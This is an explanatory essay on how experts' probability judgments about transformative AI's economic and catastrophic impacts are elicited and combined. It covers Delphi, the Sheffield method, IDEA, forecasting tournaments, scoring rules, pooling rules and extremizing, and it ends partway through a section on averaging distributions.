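# Eliciting and combining expert judgments about the impacts of transformative AI

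## Why are experts asked about AI's impacts, and what makes their answers good?

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting specialists to state what they believe about something uncertain, usually as probabilities or ranges. Granger Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* defines it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments" about an uncertain quantity or process in the experts' own field. The practice arose in systems theory and decision analysis around the mid-twentieth century. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes its later use by the UN's climate panel and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Elicitation that follows a fixed, documented protocol for choosing experts, questioning them and combining their judgments is called structured expert judgment.

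A target question is one whose answer the organisers want but nobody yet knows. Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Typical target questions about it concern economic growth in 2050, the share of adults in work, and the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe.

Researchers can settle few questions about the impacts of transformative AI by measurement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it. Even a study that isolated AI's effect would describe past systems,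 while the questions put to experts concern future ones. For catastrophes caused by AI, there is no past frequency from which to estimate a probability.

Economic models do not settle what AI's impacts will be, because their results depend on what the modeller assumes about AI. In standard models, rapid technical change can raise or lower employment in the short run and has no net effect in the long run, partly because automating some tasks raises the value of others. Growth estimates vary widely. Daron Acemoglu assumes that most tasks now exposed to AI are low in value or hard to automate reliably, and estimates that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Anton Korinek models an economy after AI can do most human work, and finds that productivity growth could exceed 18% a year.

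Governments have to make decisions before the uncertainty about AI's impacts is resolved. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed a statement titled "We Must Act Now". Korinek, one of its organisers, described the profession as "driving in the fog", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'We are driving in the fog'*. A finance ministry that consults no one still has to set a training budget, and so acts on somebody's unstated guess. Knol and colleagues describe elicitation in such cases as a temporary summary of limited knowledge, on which policy can be based until research improves.

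Expert elicitation also has limits. Morgan warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science, and Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, would use it only where other data are insufficient and more are unlikely to become available. Morgan's later paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, adds that on some topics nobody knows enough to make an informed prediction. The state of AI in 2050 might be one of those topics.

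Experts' answers differ widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute was paraphrasing a news report, and Amodei may have meant a wider class of disasters. Experts on the institute's own panel gave a 2% chance by 2050, and 5% by 2100, of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Extinction should be less likely than that, so if the paraphrase is right, the disagreement is larger than these figures suggest. Experts also disagree about economic growth, even when they assume the same rapid AI progress. Under that assumption, Karger and colleagues found that the median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s was 5.3% among AI experts and 3.5% among economists. An economy doubles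 in about 13 years at the first rate and 20 years at the second.

### Probabilities, ranges and scores

An expert can answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. For a quantity or a date, experts usually give quantiles, which are values they think the true answer has a stated chance of not exceeding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, experts estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The 25% quantile was 2039, the 50% quantile (the median) was 2050, and the 75% quantile was 2065. These dates assume that the panel reaches this agreement before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone with exactly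 these views would therefore put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not the 50% that "median 2050" suggests.

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. The most familiar, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible.

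In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Another expert who said 80% would have a squared error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if one of these governments did restrict a release, and 0.64 if none did. The median expert's squared error would be 0.25 either way.

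The Brier score is also proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, their expected score, where lower is better, is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 80% has an expected score of 0.16 if they report 80%, 0.20 if they report 100%, and 0.25 if they report 50%. If the penalty were the distance from the outcome, without squaring, the same forecaster would do best by reporting 100%, so the scoring would reward exaggeration.

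A good score depends on both calibration and information. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, so of the events a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Information, which statisticians often call sharpness, is how narrow and specific the forecasts are. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. Anyone can therefore check sharpness as soon as the forecasts are made, but checking calibration requires the outcomes of a good number of them.

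A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. If 60 of 200 yes-or-no questions about AI come out yes, a forecaster who knows only that about 30% of such questions do, and says 30% every time, is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one question from another. A second forecaster says 90% on 50 of the questions and 10% on the other 150. Forty-five of the first group and 15 of the second come out yes, so this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated. The two forecasters' Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.21 and 0.09. The difference of 0.12 equals the variance of the second forecaster's probabilities and comes entirely from separating the likely questions from the unlikely ones.

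The opposite failure is overconfidence, where an expert gives narrow ranges and the true values repeatedly fall outside them. This is why Roger Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their results on test questions, scores calibration and information separately.

### Capability, effect and policy

Karger and colleagues ask separately whether AI will become capable of doing a large amount of valuable work, how that would affect growth, jobs and inequality, and what governments should do. Someone who says that AI will cause mass unemployment, so governments should introduce a basic income, has answered all three questions at once.

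AI's impact depends on more than its capabilities, because firms may adopt it slowly, regulators may object, and customers may prefer a person. Karger and colleagues therefore told respondents that their scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress described what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a human, not how widely people used it. They then collected conditional forecasts, which assume that a given scenario has happened. If two economists still disagree about growth when both assume rapid progress, their disagreement must come from something other than AI's capabilities.

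Most of the expert disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, with the pace of progress mattering less. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a different explanation, that growth forecasts differ largely because AI researchers anticipate artificial general intelligence and most economists do not. A company survey gives this second explanation some support. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, yet the link between AI doing more of a person's own work and higher unemployment was very similar in both groups. The explanation may depend on whether one compares experts with each other or company staff with the public.

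Policy differs from the other two because it involves values. Whether retraining schemes would raise employment is a factual question, on which experts can be right or wrong, but whether the gain would justify the cost depends on values. Hanea and colleagues advise keeping facts and values as far apart as possible, but surveys often mix them. When the institute's panellists judged whether AI's overall impact on the US would be positive or negative, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public chose positive. That gap may come partly from different forecasts and partly from different values, and the percentages alone can't separate the two.

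### Who answers

AI researchers know how the systems work and which problems look hard to the people working on them. They have no special knowledge of labour markets, and even their forecasts of AI capabilities have included large errors. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared this and other forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts generally underestimated its pace, though by less than most.

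Company staff see new systems early and use them heavily. At Anthropic, 59% of staff say that AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. But company staff work where AI is most useful, and they have a financial and career stake in its success. Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. That scoring covers a few questions over a short period and includes Todd's own forecasts as a member of the institute's panel, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

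Economists know how slowly earlier technologies spread and how far growth usually strays from its trend. This knowledge has served them well so far, since AI has had little visible effect on output or employment. But it is disputed whether history is a good guide to a technology that may itself do research. Policy researchers understand governments and institutions but may not know the engineering or the economics in depth. Specialists in the same field can also disagree. The foreign-policy specialists in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* "disagreed on almost everything" about AI in 2035.

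Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence research competition. They are used to working with probabilities, and their advantage lasted over several years of geopolitical questions. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Members of the public lack technical knowledge, but they know their own jobs, and their values count as much as anyone's in deciding what ought to be done.

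None of these labels guarantees good judgment. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) had experts predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts ranked each other consistently, but the rankings were a poor guide to performance. A label also describes only the people who agreed to take part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts for a survey that took eight hours on average, and 147 (about 3%) finished it. They reweighted the economists by experience and region to match those they had invited, but this could not correct for traits they did not measure, such as a strong prior interest in AI.

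### Why AI is a hard case

The questions put to experts are often unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked. It cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Many readers would think the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. Rewording a question while keeping the same definition can change the answer by ten to fifteen years.

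Few forecasts of AI's impacts have come due. Most of those that have concern benchmarks and company revenue over a year or two, and skill at these may not carry over to forecasting the labour market of 2050. Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to judge. If no catastrophe has happened by 2050, a forecaster who gave it a 2% chance will have a better Brier score than one who gave it 25% (0.0004 against 0.0625), but this would be only weak evidence against the second forecaster, since an event with a 25% chance fails to happen three times in four.

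Clearer definitions remove some disagreement among experts, but Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Karger and colleagues found larger differences within their groups of respondents than between them. Among their AI experts, the middle half of answers for the chance of slow progress by 2030 ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

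## How do structured elicitation protocols work?

People make predictable errors, such as overconfidence, when they estimate uncertain quantities, and elicitation protocols are designed to reduce those errors. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people, most with a background in marine ecology, to forecast 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of stranded turtles. Participants gave a range for each quantity and said how sure they were that it contained the true value. The researchers then rescaled every range to 80% confidence, so about 80% of the ranges should have contained the true value. Thirteen of the true values became known, and the typical participant's ranges contained nine of them, or 69%. Part of that shortfall may come from the rescaling, which participants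 had not yet seen. The typical man's ranges contained the true value 61% of the time and the typical woman's 81%, partly because the women gave wider ranges.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number that comes up, makes overconfidence worse. Someone who starts with a best guess and then sets a range around it usually makes the range too narrow. Availability is the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, so an expert who has just read about a cyberattack may overrate the chance of another. In groups, members also introduce errors when they defer to whoever is senior or confident, or go along with the majority and keep their doubts to themselves.

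### Delphi

The Delphi technique, which originated at RAND in the late 1940s, replaces the meeting with a series of anonymous questionnaires. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the classical form. In the first round, each expert works alone and lists the issues that matter for the topic. A facilitator merges the lists into one questionnaire, and in the second round each expert privately answers it with numbers, such as the year by which some event will have happened. The facilitator then sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. In the third round, experts can change their answers, and the facilitator may ask anyone outside the quartiles for reasons and share them anonymously with the others. Rounds continue until the answers settle. The group's forecast is the mean or median of the final round, with every expert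 counting equally.

Because answers are anonymous, panellists can't tell a junior panellist's estimate from a famous one's, and experts can change their minds without embarrassment. In practice, most organisers skip the open first round, and many never collect the reasons for the estimates.

Rowe and Wright's systematic review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found 12 studies in which Delphi was more accurate than the simple average of judgments from people who never interacted, two in which it was less accurate and two in which they tied. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Its advantage over the simple average is somewhat weaker than the count suggests, because only five of the 12 studies found a clear gain, and two of those may report the same data. In the other seven, the gain was too small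 to be statistically significant, or appeared only on some questions or for some people. In one of these seven, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. In one of the two studies where Delphi was less accurate than the simple average, Delphi groups ended up further from the truth than their own first-round average on seven of eight items. Many of the experiments also tested students on almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter, rather than experts on forecasts in their own field.

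It is less clear that the feedback causes the improvement. In some experiments, a control group that answered again without feedback did as well as the Delphi group or better. But the feedback in those experiments was usually only an average. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright compared people who saw the group's average, people who saw other members' reasons but no average, and people who saw nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth. The others changed their forecasts more but improved less. So the exchange of reasons seems to be the useful part of Delphi, though it is also the part that organisers most often cut.

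### The Sheffield method

The statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Tony O'Hagan developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which experts meet and have to agree on an answer. The experts first read the same summary of the evidence and practise on unrelated questions. Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a median and quartiles. The facilitator shows all of these to the group, and the experts explain why their estimates differ.

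The facilitator then asks the group to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the whole discussion. Experts do not have to give up their own views. If one economist expects 2% annual growth in the 2040s and another expects 8%, neither has to accept 5%. They only have to agree on how the observer would weigh their arguments, and the observer would probably end up with a wide distribution covering both. The facilitator fits a probability distribution to the agreed numbers and shows the experts what it implies, and they adjust it until they accept it.

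Researchers have tested this last step much less than Delphi's rounds. Ordinary meetings have performed poorly against Delphi, but this is weak evidence about SHELF because those meetings generally had no private first judgments and no trained facilitator. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, object that when a group settles the weight of each opinion by talking, outsiders cannot check or repeat the process. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who reviewed these methods for the OECD, see an advantage in settling weights this way, because experts can move towards whoever knows most about a particular point. They add that a badly run discussion can leave a group more extreme and more confident than its members were at the start. The results therefore depend heavily on the facilitator, and it is hard to test a method separately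 from the person running it.

### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It combines Delphi's private rounds with open discussion, and does not require participants to agree. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 20 people, chosen mainly for their ability to understand the questions rather than for their credentials.

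In the investigate stage each expert works alone. They can consult anyone except the other participants, and they answer four questions about each quantity:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How sure are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The best guess comes third so that experts do not anchor on it when they set the range. Experts choose their own confidence level because an earlier experiment found that this reduces overconfidence. The analyst then rescales all the ranges to one level, usually 80% or 90%, to make them comparable. Suppose an expert gives a range of 0.08 to 0.50 and a best guess of 0.20, and is 60% sure of the range. To reach 80%, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The distance below grows from 0.12 to 0.16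 and the distance above from 0.30 to 0.40, so the new range is 0.04 to 0.60. For a yes-or-no event, experts give only their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability.

In the discuss stage, everyone sees all the estimates, labelled with codenames, along with the group average. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value higher or lower. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these. The protocol does not specify how to combine them. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, most users take a simple average, though an analyst can use weights from Cooke's classical model.

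The reef study tested the whole sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, and 58 people completed both rounds. After the discussion, 44 of them changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. The typical group's ranges contained 69% of the true values before discussion and 77% after it, close to the ideal 80%, and its error fell by about an eighth. Averaging reduced error more than discussion did, since even before discussion the typical group's error was about a quarter lower than the typical individual's. Pooling all 58 people gave no better results than a group of five to nine.

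The study had no control group, so the gains after discussion could have come from thinking about the questions a second time. A later study has a similar weakness. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) had five IDEA groups predict whether 25 published findings in social and behavioural science would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. The groups did well, with 84% of their predictions correct, but plain surveys and prediction markets had scored between 58% and 86% on other sets of findings, so it is hard to say how much the protocol contributed.

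### One question in Delphi and IDEA

One reef question shows where the two protocols differ. Participants estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, surveyors would count per two-minute tow of a diver behind a boat at Rib Reef in 2016. In one group, all but one expert gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the remaining guess was so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The surveyors' figure was 0.14.

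In a different group, a participant who had entered 60 wrote that this was a mistake and changed it to 0.6. Another had been wrong about where on the coast the reef was, and lowered their guess to 4. These errors came out because people saw how far their estimates were from everyone else's and had a chance to say why.

A Delphi panel would have started with the same private estimates. The experts would not have talked to each other, but the facilitator would have sent them the median and quartiles, and the expert with the very high guess would probably have noticed the gap and checked it. If the facilitator had used the median as the group's answer, it would have been 0.5 or less from the first round, since only one guess was above that. Much of IDEA's improvement on this question therefore came from undoing the effect of one high guess on the mean.

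Discussion has a clearer advantage when experts interpret a question differently. Two of the 14 reef questions were ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had reviewed them. Answers to those two varied widely until the facilitator clarified the wording. Delphi panellists can't ask each other what a phrase means, so a misreading can persist through every round.

The starfish example also shows that a better estimate can still lead to the wrong conclusion. The Australian Institute of Marine Science treats 0.22 starfish per tow as the start of an outbreak. The group's final estimate of 0.32 implied an outbreak, but the true figure was below that threshold.

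### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same events, and the organisers score them when the outcomes are known. The best-known tournament began in 2011, when IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, had five university teams compete on geopolitical questions. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project used its first two years, with 199 questions, as an experiment.

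Volunteers took about two hours of tests and were then randomly assigned to a condition. Some received 45 minutes of training. The more effective version taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. Volunteers then chose their questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and entered a probability for each. They could update it as often as they liked until the question closed. They saw their own scores and a leaderboard.

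The conditions also differed in how much contact forecasters had with one another. Some worked alone, and others worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. The rest worked in online teams of up to 25 in the first year and 15 in the second, where they shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question. This version of the score adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", so it runs from 0 to 2, and someone who always said 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

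| Condition | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Year 1, alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Year 1, team | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Year 2, team | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Seeing other people's numbers helped a little and working in a team helped more, which fits Rowe and Wright's finding about reasons. But teams also received extra instruction in how to work together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of discussion. Training helped in every row, and trained individuals scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones in all four years of the project. These scores measure individual forecasters. If team members improve by adopting the same view, the average of everyone's forecasts may improve much less than their individual scores, because averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones.

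After the first year, the project put its best 60 forecasters, the first superforecasters, in five teams of 12. Their scores did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if their earlier results had been mostly luck. They scored 0.19 on the measure used in the table, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports no such slide in the following year either. They also worked unusually hard, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in the regular teams. Because the project did not assign forecasters to the elite teams at random, the data cannot separate talent from effort or from the benefit of good teammates.

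Updating mattered because early certainty was often wrong. Forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, which gave people many chances to correct themselves and learn from their scores.

Even strong methods fail on some questions. One was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters first put the probability at about 20%, then lowered it over the following weeks. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored worse on it (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31).

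### Does discussion share information or produce false consensus?

Critics of group methods argue that people converge because they are in a group, and that organisers mistake the convergence for knowledge. *Delphi Critique*, an early attack on the technique, calls its product "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". There is evidence for this view. Delphi panels nearly always converge over the rounds but do not always become more accurate. In Rowe and Wright's experiment, people who saw only an average changed their answers more than those who saw reasons, but not reliably towards the truth. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cautiously concludes that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger".

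Defenders reply that discussion brings out facts and misunderstandings that private estimates leave hidden, and that the danger comes from requiring agreement. Hanea and colleagues tested part of this on data from IDEA groups in the IARPA tournament, in which 150 people answered 155 questions over four years. If group members had copied one another, their answers should have become more strongly correlated after the discussion, once the analysts allowed for how each question turned out. The correlations were effectively the same before and after. The reef participants were also reluctant to follow the group, typically changing their best estimate on only three of 13 questions.

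The evidence favours discussion that ends in a private estimate, at least for questions that resolve within about a year. How much discussion helps seems to depend on whether the experts know different things. In one experiment all the panellists had the same information, and Delphi did no better than a plain average. AI specialists who have read the same papers and tested the same models may be in a similar position. If so, a panel that mixes engineers, economists and people who know particular industries has more to gain from discussion.

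Researchers are using these protocols on AI. A team at MIT has run a Delphi study of AI risks, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA to estimate the inputs of risk models. Experts were told that they didn't have to agree or change their first answers. The second round was less successful in an OECD study. Baret and colleagues asked computer scientists to judge whether AI could answer questions from tests designed for people, held a three-hour online meeting, and invited everyone to revise their ratings. Experts often explained at the meeting how their views had changed, but none of them changed their ratings in the survey, so the recorded ratings reflected their views before the discussion.

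When a panel converges, organisers can show this by publishing the estimates from both rounds, with the reasons experts gave for changing theirs. Hemming and colleagues' guide recommends reporting every expert's final estimate alongside the group's, so that decision-makers can see how much the experts still disagreed.

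## How are differing judgments combined into one forecast?

Most elicitations end with private estimates that still differ, and whoever reports the result usually has to combine them into one forecast. Some researchers prefer to publish the estimates separately, and others weight them using Cooke's classical model. The simplest rules for combining estimates need no other information, but they can give very different forecasts.

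Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%.

### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The mean of the probabilities, or linear pool, is the sum of the *n* estimates divided by *n*:

*P* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The five experts' mean forecast is 12.6%, and the expert who said 50% accounts for 10 of those 12.6 percentage points. The expert who said 0.1% has almost no influence. If they had said one in a billion, the mean would still round to 12.6%.

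The median is the middle estimate, 2%. It would still be 2% if the highest estimate had been 99%. According to Mboup and Wurtzel's *Battle of the Forecasts*, the Philadelphia Fed reports the median of its quarterly survey of about 40 economic forecasters because extreme answers have little effect on the median. In a small panel, though, the median can jump when one person joins or leaves.

The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool, works on odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 10% becomes 1 to 9. The analyst multiplies the experts' odds, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability:

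*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and *P* = *O* / (1 + *O*)

This gives 2.9%. The method is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so the ratio between two estimates matters, not the difference. On that scale, 0.1% and 50% are about equally far from the result, in opposite directions. If the lowest expert had said one in a million, the result would fall to 0.7%. If they had said exactly zero, the result would be zero whatever the others said, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the "veto effect".

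Organisers can also trim the estimates, dropping the highest and lowest before taking the mean. The table shows how each result changes when one of the two extreme experts does not take part.

| Rule | All five experts | Without the 50% expert | Without the 0.1% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.6% | 3.3% | 15.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 4.3% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
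| Median | 2% | 1.5% | 6% |

### Why the experts differ

The right rule depends on why the experts differ. The mean is right when one of several views is correct and nobody knows which. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a claim about "Cambridge" that has a 30% chance of being true if the questioner means the English city and an 80% chance if they mean the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true, which is the mean of the two. For the five experts, the mean is right if each has a one-in-five chance of having the correct picture of AI risk.

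Decision-makers who see the panel this way should use the mean to calculate expected losses. Suppose a safety measure would certainly prevent the catastrophe and would cost 5% as much as the damage. It is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is 12.6%, but not if it is 2.9%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean on similar grounds. If one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and you can't tell which to trust, it argues for the mean, 5.5%, over the geometric mean of odds, which gives 3.2%.

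The geometric mean of the experts' odds comes from averaging their log odds. If the experts start with the same probability and each then updates on what they learn, the change in an expert's log odds measures the strength of that expert's evidence. Averaging therefore gives the belief of an imaginary expert whose evidence had the average strength (*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, 2024). This is reasonable when the experts have seen much the same evidence and judged its strength differently. The median suits cases where most experts are roughly right and a few answers are wild or mistaken.

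All of these rules give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, which can be wrong when experts hold different evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it. An observer who sees it land heads should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If two observers both say 2/3 because they saw the same flip, the combined answer is still 2/3. If they each saw a different flip of that coin land heads, the answer is 4/5. The forecasts alone don't show which case applies.

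### Extremizing

The usual remedy is extremizing, which moves the combined forecast towards 0 or 100%:

*t*(*p*) = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

This multiplies the log odds by *a*. When *a* is 1 nothing changes, and when *a* is 2.43 a forecast of 60% becomes 73%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why average forecasts tend to be underconfident, or too close to 50%. The first reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best estimate is 99%, an expert's error can raise it by at most one point but can lower it by many, so errors pull the mean towards the middle. This mostly doesn't affect the median, but the second reason affects both. Forecasters who know that they lack some of the evidence sensibly keep their forecasts closer to 50%, but the group as a whole has more of the evidence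 than any one member. If everyone says 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident.

They tested this on 80 yes-or-no questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project. For each question, they grouped forecasters by self-rated expertise, then looked for the value of *a* that gave the best Brier score.

| Forecasters | Rule | Best *a* | Brier score before | Brier score after |
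|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher self-rated expertise | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Higher self-rated expertise | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower self-rated expertise | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Lower self-rated expertise | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations, since the median needed less extremizing than the mean, and people who thought they knew more hedged less. The gains are probably overstated, however, because the researchers chose *a* after seeing how the same 80 questions came out. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the mean was on the wrong side of 50% and extremizing would have made the forecast worse.

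A companion study, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), averaged log odds and then extremized the average with a single parameter. This method beat several widely used rules on 69 geopolitical events, using forecasts from over 1,300 people. Both studies were done by overlapping teams and tested only geopolitical forecasts. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* acknowledges that extremizing has worked in practice but criticizes it for giving the analyst a free parameter to choose.

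Extremizing can make a forecast worse when the experts' information overlaps. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) give an example with loans in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*. Two analysts start with no idea how often borrowers default, so each puts the chance of default at 50%. One then sees two borrowers default and moves to 75%. The other sees one default and one repay, and stays at 50%. The mean of their forecasts is 62.5%. If they looked at four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted and the best combined forecast is 67%, which is more extreme than the mean. If they had one borrower in common, that borrower must have defaulted, because both of the first analyst's borrowers did. Then two of three borrowers defaulted and the best combined forecast is 60%, less extreme than the mean.

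When experts talk before giving a final estimate, they share information, so their final estimates need less extremizing than their first ones. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar would average the forecasts of people who work closely together and use stronger methods only for people who study separate sources. AI specialists are probably closer to the first group.

AI forecasters have the same problem with shared information. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, review work showing that the forecasts of leading language models can be highly correlated, so a weaker but different model may add more than a stronger, similar one. They also tested linear pools, with weights learned from earlier questions. In 11 of 16 groups of models, at least one pair of weaker models did better than the strongest single model. Each group had about 70 pairs, so a few of these results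 may be luck. Adding more models did not consistently help.

An average forecast should be moved away from what the experts believed before they saw their evidence, rather than always away from 50% as in the formula above. In a place where it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% means that the experts have seen signs of rain. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) therefore recommends moving that forecast up, whereas that formula would move it down.

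For the five experts, the result depends heavily on the starting point. Doubling the distance in log odds between the starting point and their geometric mean of 2.9% gives 0.09% if they started from 50%, and 8% if they started from 1%. Past records give a base rate to use as the starting point for rain, but not for AI catastrophes.

### Averaging distributions or averaging quantiles

For quantities such as economic growth, experts give probability distributions, which can be averaged in two ways. Suppose two economists forecast annual growth in the late 2040s. Both give a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of one percentage point, but one centres it on 2% and the other on 10%.

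The linear pool averages the probabilities that the economists give to each growth rate. The result has two peaks, at 2% and 10%, and almost nothing between them. Its variance is the average of the economists' variances plus the variance of their means:

(1 + 1)/2 + (10 − 2)²/4 = 1 + 16 = 17

The middle 90% of this distribution runs from 0.7% to 11.3%.

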